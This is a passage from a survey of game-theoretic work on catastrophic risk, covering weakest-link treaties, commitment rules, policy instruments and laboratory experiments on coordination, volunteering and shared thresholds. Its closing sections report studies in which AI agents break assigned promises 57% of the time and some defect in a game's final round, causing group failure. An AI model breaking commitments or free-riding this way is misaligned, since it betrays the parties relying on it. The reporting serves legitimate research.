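A treaty's minimum membership has to be n − k + 1, which means six of the farms for the well but all ten tenants for the candle house. If each actor has an independent 5% chance of refusing whatever the terms, the tenants' treaty fails 40% of the time, while the chance that fewer than six farms join is below 1 in 10,000. If k is unknown, nobody can tell what minimum to write into the treaty, which adds to the problem Barrett found with unknown thresholds.

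### Paying the weakest link

Sometimes a country is willing to join a treaty but wants less protection than the others. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, study treaties for weakest-link goods such as the dykes on Anarchia. If all countries are identical, a treaty adds nothing, because they already want the same level of protection. If they differ and can't pay each other, no treaty that raises the level is stable, because it would have to include the country that wants the least protection, and that country is better off outside.

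Payments change this. In one of their examples, four countries would choose levels of 8, 8.3, 8.3 and 9.1 on their own, so without a treaty they all get 8. The best level for the four together is 8.6. By staying in a treaty at that level instead of leaving, the country that wants the lowest level loses 0.82 and the two in the middle lose 0.17 each, while the country that wants the highest gains 2.54. It can compensate the other three and still gain 1.39. The other three couldn't sustain a treaty among themselves, so the larger treaty is more stable here.

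The treaty breaks down if one country wants a far lower level than the rest. If the first country is replaced by one that would choose a level of only 5, the joint gain from a treaty among all four rises from 4.6 to 144.5, but the treaty is no longer stable. The weakest country would now gain 11.6 by leaving. The strongest would lose only 5.7 by leaving, because the other three would still agree on a level of 7.9. It therefore won't pay the weakest enough to stay. In the 2020 version of *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, the differences between countries that make a treaty stable likewise tend to leave little to gain from it.

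The strongest country can negotiate with only the weakest. In the same example, a treaty between those two raises the level from 5 to 8.3. The strongest gains 88.9, the weakest loses only 11.1, and the treaty secures nearly the whole joint gain. The two middle countries contribute up to 8.3 without any treaty and make no payments.

The result for identical countries also assumes that they settle on the best of many equilibria. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, describe containing COVID-19 as a weakest-link game and warn that experiments don't support this assumption. If large groups tend to settle on low levels of effort, a treaty may be worth having even when everyone wants the same thing.

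Countries may also not know how much protection the others are willing to provide. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link" Aggregator Function*, imagine two countries trying to keep weapons from a common enemy, who will look for the least guarded source. Each knows only its own costs, and contributes less than it would like in case the other contributes even less. If they can tell each other only whether their situation is favourable, they won't be honest, because each wants the other to expect a lot from it. If they can reveal their exact costs, honesty is an equilibrium and both do better. Governments often have good reason to want secrecy about sources, but it can therefore weaken the common defence.

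### Promises that depend on other promises

A minimum-participation clause is either on or off. *Preventing Global Catastrophes* (Matsushima, 2023) proposes a more graduated rule. Each country announces the most it is willing to contribute, and a formula fixed in advance sets each country's commitment at or below its announced limit. A country may publicly lower its limit at any time, but it may not secretly break its commitment.

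Suppose there are 100 countries. A full contribution of 1 costs a country 2 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. Under an earlier rule by MacKay and colleagues, every country contributes the lowest limit that any of them has announced. This gives each country a reason to announce a high limit, since the others will match it, but a single country that announces zero reduces everyone's contribution to zero.

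Matsushima's rule reduces contributions in small steps instead. If a step comes with the first holdout and every tenth one after it, the first holdout makes each of the other 99 countries cut its contribution by 1/99. The holdout loses 1 from these cuts combined, exactly what it saves by not contributing, and Matsushima assumes that countries contribute when they are indifferent. The next nine holdouts trigger no further cut, so one stubborn country may tempt up to nine others to join it. An eleventh would trigger another cut, so the remaining 90 countries keep contributing, at about 99% of their limits. If 50 refuse, the other 50 still contribute about 94%.

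The steps can be this small only if a contribution does far more good in total than it costs. If a contribution cost 50 instead of 2, the first holdout would have to trigger a cut of 49%. Matsushima also assumes that all countries are identical, negotiate in one place and generally keep their word. A country that promises 1 and secretly contributes nothing gains at first. Matsushima expects this to delay the next round of negotiations, and the loss from the delay may deter countries from cheating.

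The rule suits dangers that depend on a total, such as emissions, but not the candle house, where slightly less restraint from everyone else would only add to the danger from a holdout.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, go further and let each player publish a plan of what they will do for every combination of the others' actions. A smart contract, a blockchain program that nobody can change after launch, could enforce these plans. An outcome can occur only if it fits every player's plan.

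In the candle house, both tenants could publish the plan "I will do what my neighbour does". These plans are consistent with both refraining or both lighting candles, but both tenants prefer to refrain. If one tenant instead planned to light candles regardless, the neighbour would light them too, and the first tenant would get −0.5 instead of 0. The same plans also sustain restraint in the prisoner's dilemma version of Conitzer's button game, where trust alone could not.

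With two players, published plans can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee on their own. In the candle house, each player can guarantee −0.5, so the plans can sustain mutual restraint but also mutual recklessness. With four or more players, or three who each have at least three possible actions, the plans can sustain every outcome. For example, with four tenants, they can sustain one tenant lighting candles while the other three refrain, even though each of the three would rather light candles too.

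This result is promising because plans can always sustain the best outcome for the group, even if every player would normally be tempted to deviate. But plans can also sustain bad outcomes, and the result gives no reason to expect the best one. To sustain a bad outcome, Gudmundsson and Hougaard arrange the plans so that if a player changes theirs, no outcome fits everyone's plans. The result depends on ranking this as worse than anything else, which is odd because countries whose plans clash will still do something, and the deviating country may prefer that to the bad outcome.

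To narrow the possibilities, they look for simple plans that are safe to publish. They recommend matching the other players' lowest contribution in a weakest-link game, and matching the others' average, rounded down, where contributions add up. In both cases, one player who never contributes brings everyone's contribution down to zero. This does no further harm on Anarchia, but with emission cuts it loses everything the other players could have achieved. Matsushima's small steps avoid that loss.

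A smart contract can hold deposits and pay them out, so it suits promises to contribute money. But it can't detect whether a laboratory has secretly run an experiment. If a laboratory promises to abstain, somebody still has to check that it does, and the laboratory has to put down a deposit that it loses if it breaks the promise.

### Which instrument suits which game

Governments can support commitments in several ways, and most of them depend on which game the actors are playing.

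| Instrument | If any one can cause the harm | If any one can prevent it | If one actor stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Leave fewer possible causes | May exclude a rescuer | Fail if the outsider has its own supply |
| Liability | Deters those who can pay | Works best if the law names who must act | Fails beyond the courts' reach |
| Side payments | Invite holdouts | Compensate the volunteer | Still work if the others can cover the cost |
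| Verification | Reassures those who fear the others | Shows whether a backup must act | Leaves doubt about the outsider |

If each actor has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by mistake, limiting access from a hundred actors to ten lowers the risk from 63% to 9.6%. But one careless outsider with a 20% chance of causing one would raise the risk to 28%. Access limits therefore work best where everyone depends on the same scarce material or supplier.

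Liability is a weak deterrent to very large harms because few actors could pay for them. Suppose a company gains 1 from an act that has a 5% chance of doing 100 in damage to others. The expected damage is 5, but if the company owns only 10, its expected payment is only 0.5, so it goes ahead. Compulsory insurance for the full 100 would cost it at least 5, which would deter it. Liability can also make people act in a volunteer's dilemma. If ten actors each gain 10 when at least one of them acts, and acting costs 1, making each pay 90 when nobody acts would lower the chance that nobody acts from 7.7% to 0.6%.

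Side payments are more useful for getting someone to act than for getting everyone to abstain. If a rescue costs a witness 12 and is worth 10 to each of four witnesses, none will attempt it unpaid. But if the other three pay 1 each, the rescuer gains 1 and each of the others gains 9. If one refuses to pay, the other two can still fund the rescue by paying 1.5 each. Suppose instead that any of ten actors could cause a catastrophe that would cost the rest of the world 100. Buying restraint from nine is worth little without the tenth, so each has a reason to hold out for most of the 100. The payments would also reward others for acquiring the same power.

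Verification helps most when fear is the main motive. Suppose each of the ten tenants thinks every other tenant is 90% likely to give up candles, which is too low for any of them to refrain. If an inspection finds hidden candles 80% of the time, a tenant who passes it is 97.8% likely to refrain, which is high enough. If one tenant refuses to let the inspectors in, the other nine should refrain only if they think that tenant is at least 80% likely to refrain, and the refusal gives them reason to doubt that.

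## Laboratory experiments in which one participant can harm the group

Economists have run experiments in which paid participants have to guess how the others in their group will act, because either the least careful or the most eager member decides the result for everyone. The experiments show how much people trust each other when one person can harm the group, and what helps when trust is low.

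### Large groups and pairs

The classic experiment is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. In each round, every participant privately picked a whole number from 1 to 7, much as an islander on Anarchia chooses the height of a dyke. A participant who picked x, in a group whose smallest number was m, earned

0.6 + 0.2m − 0.1x.

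If everyone picks 7, each earns 1.30, and if everyone picks 1, each earns 0.70. Someone who picks 7 while another person picks 1 earns only 0.10. The game has seven Nash equilibria, one for each number that everyone could pick together, and everyone prefers the higher ones. If one of sixteen people picks 1 instead of 7 while the rest pick 7, that person loses 0.60 and the other fifteen lose 18 in total.

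*When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) reviews this experiment and those that followed it. Groups of 14 to 16 people played for ten rounds, and their choices quickly fell to the worst of the seven equilibria. Other researchers got the same result with groups of 6 to 14. Pairs did much better, but they reached the best equilibrium only when the same two people stayed together, not when partners were randomly reassigned.

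Picking one number higher costs 0.10 and returns 0.20 if everybody else goes at least that high, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that is at least 50%. In a pair, this means the partner has to be 50% likely to go that high, while in a group of sixteen, each of the other fifteen has to be 95.5% likely. This explains why large groups fail, but not why changing partners matters, since a stranger also has to be only 50% likely. Two people who stay together can learn what to expect of each other and can risk a high number in the hope that the other will follow. Governments deal with the same rivals for decades, which should help them in the same way if only a few governments are involved.

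In four of the six large-group sessions, the researchers then removed the cost of picking a high number, so nobody could lose by picking 7. The groups soon reached the best outcome. When the researchers brought the cost back for five more rounds, choices fell to the bottom again. Seeing everyone cooperate when it was free evidently gave participants little confidence that others would cooperate when it wasn't. A good safety record from a period when nobody had much to gain by being careless may be equally weak evidence that people will be careful when they do.

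In a related experiment that the same researchers published in 1991, nine people played a game in which payoffs depended on the group's middle number instead of its smallest. Pulling a group down from a number that everyone had picked would take five of the nine, so no one could do it alone. These groups stayed close to the middle number of their first round, whether or not it was a good one, instead of sliding to the bottom. This is encouraging for catastrophes that take several actors to cause. However, Devetag and Ortmann point out that the payoffs also differed in other ways. For instance, people could lose money by straying far from the middle number. The higher threshold may therefore not fully explain the result.

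Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule alongside the best-shot rule. Hirshleifer had expected people to contribute efficiently under the weakest-link rule. According to Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, this prediction held with two players and fairly well with three. With four or more, contributions typically fell quickly to the minimum.

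### Talking and leading

Devetag and Ortmann nevertheless conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both inside and outside the laboratory. Groups do better when the best outcome pays more or when effort costs less. They also did better in an experiment with more rounds and smaller amounts at stake in each, so that trying a high number cost little. Groups gradually chose higher levels when participants had 101 to choose from instead of seven, and twice as many rounds. This is encouraging for emission cuts or arms reductions, which countries can make gradually. It is less encouraging where a single breach is enough to cause the catastrophe, because even a cautious attempt to trust others can end in disaster.

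Communication greatly helps pairs coordinate. In a stag hunt that Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross published in 1992, each of two players could take a safe 800 points, or try for 1,000 and get nothing if the other played safe. Trying for 1,000 is worthwhile only if the other player is at least 80% likely to try too. Pairs who couldn't communicate often failed to reach the better outcome. Many pairs still failed when only one player could send a message, but none did when both could.

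Large groups are harder to talk into cooperating. Cartwright and colleagues describe an experiment by Weber and others in which one player in a game of the van Huyck type read out a prepared statement after the second round, urging everyone to coordinate. The speech worked in groups of two but not in groups of ten, where each listener knew what the speaker wanted but still had to guess what the other eight listeners would do. In other experiments, a manager who could both send messages and change the players' rewards was more successful, and groups also did better when all members could communicate before playing.

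Cartwright and colleagues tested whether a leader's example works better than words. They recruited 108 people at the University of Kent and used the same payoffs as van Huyck and colleagues. In some groups of four, a leader chose first and the others saw that choice before making their own. The leader was either a randomly selected member or whoever chose first. Each group played ten rounds, and after each round its members learned only the lowest number chosen.

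| Group | Average earnings, all rounds | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, no leader | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Four players, no leader | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Four players, random leader | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Four players, volunteer leader | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

Any player can guarantee themselves 0.70 by always picking 1. Groups of four without a leader earned slightly less than they would have if everyone had always picked 1. Groups of four with a leader did better, and by the last round they did nearly as well as groups of three. Volunteers were not significantly better leaders than people the computer picked at random.

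Some of this improvement arises because followers who have seen the leader's number have only two other people to worry about, the same as in a group of three. But seeing the leader pick 7 had a further effect. In the first round, followers of a leader who picked 7 picked 5.2 on average, compared with 4.3 in groups of three without a leader. The first round is the best test because in later rounds a leader may pick 7 only because the group is already doing well.

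Leaders also helped groups recover. Among groups whose lowest number was 1 in some round, 12 of the 37 with a leader later got back to 5 or higher, compared with none of the 26 without one. The researchers blame the remaining failures mainly on the leaders, who picked 7 in only about a third of rounds and picked 1 in almost a quarter. Their caution is understandable, because a leader who picks 7 earns 0.10 if even one follower picks 1, while picking 1 guarantees 0.70. The same fear would discourage a government or a company from being the first to hold back.

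Telling participants only the lowest number made the test harder. Earlier experiments had found that groups coordinate more easily when they see everyone's choices, because a player can then show the others that higher numbers are possible. If only the minimum is public, participants cannot tell whether one of the sixteen was careless or all of them were. Inspectors' reports on how careful each actor is may therefore build more trust than a record of accidents.

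### Acting on a private clue

People in these games hurt the group because they doubt each other, but in the unilateralist's curse that Bostrom and colleagues described, they do so because they trust their own judgement too much. Lewis and colleagues tested this in eight main experiments with 1,518 people and three supplementary ones with 847. Participants in each experiment shared a goal but had different information, and any of them could impose an event on all the others. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to imagined scenarios, while members of the public played games for money.

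Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, describes the game in the fifth experiment and simulates it on a computer. A prize of either one cent or one dollar is equally likely to be in box A or box B. If any member of the group chooses B, the group has to open B. Otherwise it opens A. Each member gets a private clue that points to one of the boxes and has a known chance of being right, from 51% to 100%. Members decide in advance how strong a clue for B has to be before they act on it.

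A person playing alone should act on any clue that favours B. In a group, a member should correct for the curse by treating the others' inaction as evidence for A. Suppose all n members act on clues of strength t or more, and that the strengths are evenly spread between 50% and 100%. Another member stays passive with probability t(2 − t) if the prize is in A and t² if it is in B. Each passive member therefore shifts the odds towards A by a factor of (2 − t)/t. The best common bar is the one at which a clue just strong enough to act on exactly offsets this evidence:

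t/(1 − t) = ((2 − t)/t)ⁿ⁻¹.

The table compares the best bar with a bar of 76% for groups of any size.

| Members | Best bar | Finds the prize with the best bar | Finds the prize with a 76% bar | Opens B when the prize is in A, with a 76% bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 68% | 6% |
| 3 | 74% | 82% | 82% | 16% |
| 10 | 89% | 89% | 77% | 45% |
| 40 | 96% | 95% | 55% | 91% |

Real people seem to use something close to the 76% bar. In Baldava's approximation of the experimental data, members of a group of three playing for one cent require a clue of about 76% on average. Members of a group of forty require only about one percentage point more, when they should require over twenty more. The group of forty would therefore find the prize barely more often than by tossing a coin, and less often than one person deciding alone. Individual bars also vary widely in the simulation, which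 further hurts a large group because it probably includes someone who will act on a weak clue.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that informal accounts of the curse often leave out that its actors are irrational. The table supports this, since a larger group does better if everybody uses the best bar. The forty members then find the prize 95% of the time, because the few with very strong clues act and the rest leave it to them. But Lewis and colleagues found that people usually don't reason this way, so the objection is not very reassuring.

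Lewis and colleagues attribute the results to two opposing tendencies. People often impose an event when their own information makes it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They also dislike being solely responsible if things turn out badly, so they sometimes decline to impose an event that looks good. The first tendency is usually stronger, so people act too often. When only a few people can act and they know the stakes are high, fear of responsibility reduces this excess.

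Baldava's approximate results suggest why this fear is less useful in large groups. Increasing the prize from one cent to one dollar raises the average bar by about four points. This moves the bar from roughly the right level to somewhat above it in a group of three, but leaves it about fifteen points too low in a group of forty. A dollar isn't a high stake, but a large group would need far more extra caution than this to make up the difference.

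Lewis and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, limiting how many people can act. In the table, reducing a group from forty members to three raises its success from 55% to 82% without anyone having to reason better. This seems more reliable than teaching forty people to treat everyone else's inaction as evidence. It also sacrifices little in this game, because three people with ordinary habits do almost as well as they possibly could.

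The policymakers, doctors and AI researchers in these studies resemble the people who might face such decisions, which makes the findings more convincing than if the participants had all been students. But participants reading a scenario have no colleagues or lawyers to consult and are not risking their careers. Those factors might make a real decision-maker more cautious, although competition and the wish to be first could have the opposite effect.

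### Teams that want different levels

Everyone in the box game wants the prize, but free driving happens when people want different things. Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues tested free driving with 144 students in Bologna in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020). The students worked in teams of two that had to agree on every decision, to roughly imitate how a government decides. After ten rounds in which two teams faced each other, groups of six teams played fifteen rounds. In each group, two teams wanted a level of 2, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. The instructions called the activity "production" and never mentioned the climate.

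In every round, each team started with 150 points and could produce up to 15 units at 4 points each. The total applied to all six teams, and each lost 10 points for every unit between the total and its preferred total. A team that prefers 10 gains 10 − 4 = 6 points from each unit it adds until the total reaches 10, and no other team can stop it. Theory therefore predicts a total of 10. The best total for the group is 6, where the six teams earn 716 points between them. At 10 they earn 620, or 87% of that.

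The actual average was 9.8, and the teams earned 82% of the best total. The teams that wanted 10 did 86% of the producing but ended up with 115 points a round, compared with 70 for the teams that wanted 2. This strongly supports Weitzman's prediction. A ban on production would have lowered the teams' earnings to 540 points, or 75% of the best total. As in the example with five nations, that result depends on the experiment treating too much and too little as equally bad.

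In half of the sessions, teams could also produce negative units, which cancelled what others had produced and cost the same 4 points each. Theory predicts that the two teams that want a total of 10 each add the maximum of 15 units, the two that want 2 each remove 15, and the two in the middle bring the total to 6. The group gets the ideal level, but the 66 units produced, positive and negative, cost 264 points, so it earns only 67% of the best total.

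| | Without counteraction | With counteraction |
|---|---|---|
| Average level | 9.8 | 5.97 |
| 95% interval for the level | 7.3 to 12.4 | −4.5 to 16.4 |
| Predicted share of the best total | 87% | 67% |
| Actual share of the best total | 82% | 34% |
| Points for a team that wants 2 | 70 | 33 |
| Points for a team that wants 6 | 109 | 67 |
| Points for a team that wants 10 | 115 | 23 |

The average level was very close to the best level, 6, but the teams earned only half of what theory predicted because the level swung so widely. It was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds, zero or below in 23%, and 15 or more in 16%. A group that alternates between −4 and 16 averages 6 but loses 600 points a round to levels its teams don't want, compared with 160 if it stays at 6. Deviations from the best level reduced the teams' earnings by 44% of the best total, and wasted effort reduced them by another 22%.

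Abatayo and colleagues think the swings came partly from restraint. The teams at the extremes used less than their full power, apparently to avoid an escalation, but this made them harder to predict. With counteraction, all six teams have to adjust to each other at the same time, whereas without it only the two teams that want 10 have to adjust to small surprises. When only two teams faced each other, swings cost just 8% of the best total. As in the number-picking games, people could adjust to one other player but not to several. The swings became smaller with experience but never stopped.

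Counteraction hurt even the teams that might have wanted it for protection. A team that preferred level 2 earned less than half as much as it did when it was powerless, and the whole group would have earned more than twice as much without any production. This weakens the case for threatening to undo another country's cooling. An earlier example in which the threat improved the result assumed that the other side would give up once it saw that its efforts were useless, but the Bologna teams did not. However, they had no way to announce a threat or negotiate before choosing, and the researchers expect that communication would help. With only six groups of each kind, the 34% is a rough figure, but the difference from 82% is very large.

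### Small stakes and second chances

Each unit of excess cost a Bologna student about five cents, and students went home with €20 on average. Whether larger stakes would lead to more care depends on whether the loss grows relative to the cost of care. If van Huyck and colleagues had multiplied every payoff by a million, a self-interested player who cared only about average earnings would still have needed to be 95.5% sure that each of the fifteen others would take care, because the cost of care would have risen by the same factor. If only the loss had grown, from twice the cost of care to a hundred times, 74% would have been enough. The experiments may therefore be too pessimistic about dangers where care requires little sacrifice and the loss is enormous.

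Because these experiments use repeated rounds, they probably overstate how well groups would handle a danger that strikes once. In the Kent experiment, all four kinds of group earned less in the first round than in the last, and the groups with leaders improved the most. The twelve groups that recovered from the lowest number could do so only because reaching it cost them a few pence and the game continued. After a real catastrophe, there may be no next round in which a better leader could try again.

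Participants also knew how many people were in the group and that one person's choice could determine the result, and in Bologna they knew exactly what each team wanted. Someone deciding whether to release a virus or start a dangerous AI project may not know how many others could do the same, or whether a single act would be enough. In the box game, people reacted too little to the size of the group even though they knew it. People who have to guess the size have even less reason to raise their threshold for acting, and could easily assume that the group is small.

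## Experiments on volunteering and shared thresholds, with people and AI agents

In the number-picking and box games, one careless or overconfident member could harm the whole group. Researchers have also tested games in which one member can save everyone and games in which the group has to reach a target together. In 2026, researchers gave several such games to AI agents, often in groups of copies of a single model.

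### More volunteers than the theory predicts

The volunteer's dilemma has an equilibrium in which each player decides at random whether to volunteer, and in that equilibrium larger groups are more likely to end up without a volunteer. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested this with groups of 2 to 12 people over twenty rounds. A player got 0.8 for volunteering, 1 if only others volunteered, and 0.2 if nobody did.

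As theory predicted, people volunteered less often in larger groups. But the share of groups without a volunteer fell as groups grew, whereas theory predicted a rise. *Application*, an online chapter that reanalyses the data, fits a model in which players usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. The table compares the model's volunteering rates with the equilibrium rates and gives the risk that results from each.

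| Group size | Each volunteers, equilibrium | Each volunteers, fitted model | Nobody volunteers, equilibrium | Nobody volunteers, fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

Mistakes pull each player's volunteering rate towards 50%, which lowers it in pairs but raises it in large groups. In a group of twelve, mistakes raise each member's rate from 12% to 20%. Since one volunteer is enough, this cuts the risk that nobody volunteers by two thirds. People also differed from each other more than this simple model allows, and a large group is more likely to include somebody who volunteers often.

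The surplus of volunteers also appears when people play only once. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, put 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia into groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. One volunteer was enough to secure €10 for every member, and volunteering cost €5 in some groups and €8 in others. When it cost €5, 31% volunteered in groups of three, close to the predicted 29%. In the group of 103, 21% volunteered, although the theory predicts less than 1%.

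Only 67% of the groups of three had a volunteer at the lower cost, and 41% at the higher one. All sixteen larger groups had at least one volunteer. In equilibrium, a group of fifteen would have succeeded 52% of the time at the lower cost and 21% at the higher one. The two largest sizes had only one group each at each cost, but the volunteering rates come from many separate decisions.

About 22 of the 103 people each paid €5 for this safety, although one of them could have provided it alone. Groups of fifteen still earned 1.8 times as much as they would have in equilibrium at the lower cost, and 4.6 times as much at the higher cost. Groups of three earned only 61% of what they could have earned by naming one volunteer in advance at the lower cost, and 34% at the higher cost, so small groups had the most to gain from coordination.

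About a fifth of the people in the largest groups chose to act for everyone at their own expense, even though a hundred others could have done so. This readiness to act is reassuring when a group needs someone to call for help, but it would be dangerous if a single act, such as publishing a pathogen's genome, could cause a catastrophe.

A real emergency also involves fear and confusion, which these experiments leave out. Darley and Latané did stage an emergency, but Kopányi-Peuker points out that each of their groups contained only one real subject. Their experiment could therefore show that an individual helps less often when others are present, but not that the victim is less likely to get help.

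Giving a group time to wait doesn't guarantee success either. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that would benefit them all. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but in roughly two thirds of those groups the volunteer acted only in the last moments.

### Reaching a shared target

Preventing many dangers takes contributions from several people. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game in which six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player contributes €0, €2 or €4. If the group's total falls short of €120, the players lose what they have left with a probability that differs between groups. Barrett used this game to introduce his theory of climate treaties.

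Half of the groups reached the target when the probability of loss was 90%, and none did when it was 10%. Failing at 10% can be reasonable, since members of a group that contributes nothing expect to keep €36 each, compared with €20 each if the group exactly reaches the target. At 90%, contributing nothing leaves them an expected €4 each, so the groups that failed did so against their own interest.

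These players could not talk to each other. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe a later version by Tavoni and colleagues. For the first three rounds, the software made three players contribute the maximum and the other three nothing, so the group had three poor members and three rich ones. Without communication, the rich kept contributing much less than the poor. When players could announce how much they planned to give, groups succeeded far more often, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference and the poor believed them.

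Communication helps much less if nobody knows the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students in Magdeburg play an earlier version of their chip game in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. The threshold was either 150 chips or equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200. Missing it cost each player either €15 or an unknown amount between €10 and €20. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

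| What the players knew | Chips pledged per group | Chips bought per group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold and the loss | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Only the threshold | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Only the loss | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

These results strongly support Barrett's theory that uncertainty about the threshold destroys cooperation while uncertainty about the loss does not. When players knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When they didn't know it, they pledged slightly more but bought only about half of what they had pledged. Sixteen of the twenty groups with an unknown threshold bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe. The other four had at most a 20% chance, and none avoided it.

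Self-interested players should buy no chips when the threshold is this uncertain, but only about 30% of the students bought none. A slightly larger share bought exactly ten, which suggests they were willing to cooperate only while it was cheap. If all ten players do this, the group's 100 chips only reach the bottom of the range, and catastrophe is still practically certain. After the €15 loss, each player ends up with €20, compared with €30 if everyone buys all twenty chips.

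In both groups that failed with a known threshold, one person had bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. When a group aims exactly at the target, every member is decisive, so one broken pledge can make the group miss it even if the other nine members keep theirs. Aiming higher would protect the group, but then each member would be tempted to let someone else buy the extra chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg's later experiment, which narrowed the range of possible thresholds, shows that groups need to know the threshold quite precisely to avoid catastrophe. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, no group avoided it when the threshold lay between 135 and 165 chips or between 140 and 160, but four of ten did when it lay between 145 and 155.

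Scientists may learn where a threshold lies only after years of delay, so Hurlstone and colleagues tested warnings that arrive halfway through the game. Their 240 participants played a version of Milinski's game in which the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $240. After five of the ten rounds, some groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $108 and $132, and others that it was between $84 and $156. The narrower range increased contributions and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably. The wider range didn't have this effect. A late warning also leaves less room to recover, because six players can contribute at most $120 in five rounds. Under the narrower range, a group that had given nothing before the warning could no longer reach the safe level of $132.

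In all these games, players protect their own money. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024), in *Climate Games*, call Milinski's design the disaster game and also use it to study other motives. In one version, a group's contributions can protect only a different group, so a purely self-interested player would give nothing. In another, players produce simulated emissions that raise the cost of preventing the disaster, and sometimes other people have to pay that cost. They also study what happens when leaders know more than citizens about the cost of prevention. These versions are closer to climate policy, in which one generation's emissions mostly harm later ones. An experiment in which everyone shares the same loss cannot show how people would behave in these other situations.

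### AI agents in the same game

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave Milinski's game to five AI models of the kind that developers might deploy in large numbers. Each group consisted of six copies of one model. As in the original game, each player started with 40 units and the group had ten rounds to contribute 120. If the group fell short, the probability that players lost their remaining units ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. A group that always chose the better of contributing nothing and exactly reaching the target would expect to keep 25.5 units per member, averaged across these probabilities.

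| Model | Units each copy contributed when there was no risk | Games that reached the target | Average expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Some of these success rates look much higher than those of people, who reached the target in half of their games at a 90% risk and in none at 10%. But four of the five models contributed about as much when there was no risk, even though contributing then helped nobody. They seem to have contributed an equal share by default, whatever the risk. Grok's groups kept contributing after they had reached the target, so they were safe but had little left.

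Inability to compare the options doesn't fully explain the habit. When the researchers asked separately which choice had the higher average payoff, three of the models mostly answered correctly and changed their answer with the risk, but they played the same way as before. When the instructions said that only the player's own payoff mattered, the Claude and Gemini models stopped contributing at zero risk but still contributed a full share at 10%. Under these instructions, only Luna contributed little at 10% and a full share at 90%. Risk aversion could explain a full contribution at 10% risk, but not at zero.

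Groups of Qwen agents usually contributed steadily for nine rounds, then gave almost nothing in the tenth and fell just short of the target. Groups of six Gemini agents never missed the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of the six, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents contributed exactly their share, so the group had nothing extra to make up for a member who stopped contributing, as in the human groups that failed because of one person. Groups of Claude or Grok agents contributed more than necessary and could still reach the target without one member's contribution.

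Users might make this problem worse by switching to whichever agent earns the most. Huynh and colleagues simulated this process. Within a single group, the member who contributes least always keeps at least as much as the others, so imitation in a population of six favoured Qwen. At a 90% risk, groups selected this way would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model were chosen at random. In a population of thirty agents that formed groups at random, imitation instead favoured the Gemini model when the risk was 50% or 90%.

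### Promises between agents

Talking helped people who knew the threshold, but AI agents may not keep their promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games. The researchers assigned the promises instead of letting the models make their own. They told each model what all the players had promised, and the model then chose its action privately. The models broke their assigned promises 57% of the time, and the rate hardly changed between groups of three and five.

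In this version of the volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer gets $0, the other players get $1 each if someone volunteers, and everyone loses $5 if nobody does. Breaking a promise can be useful. If nobody has offered to volunteer, a player who promised not to should volunteer anyway to avoid the loss. If two players have promised to volunteer, one can back out and gain $1 while the other still volunteers.

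But Shi and colleagues tested one model at a time and judged each choice as if the others would keep their promises. If both volunteers are copies of one model, they may both back out for the same reason, and then everyone loses $5. The experiment shows how individual models respond to promises, but not how often a group of them would fail. Its results also can't be compared with the human volunteering rates above, because those players heard no promises.

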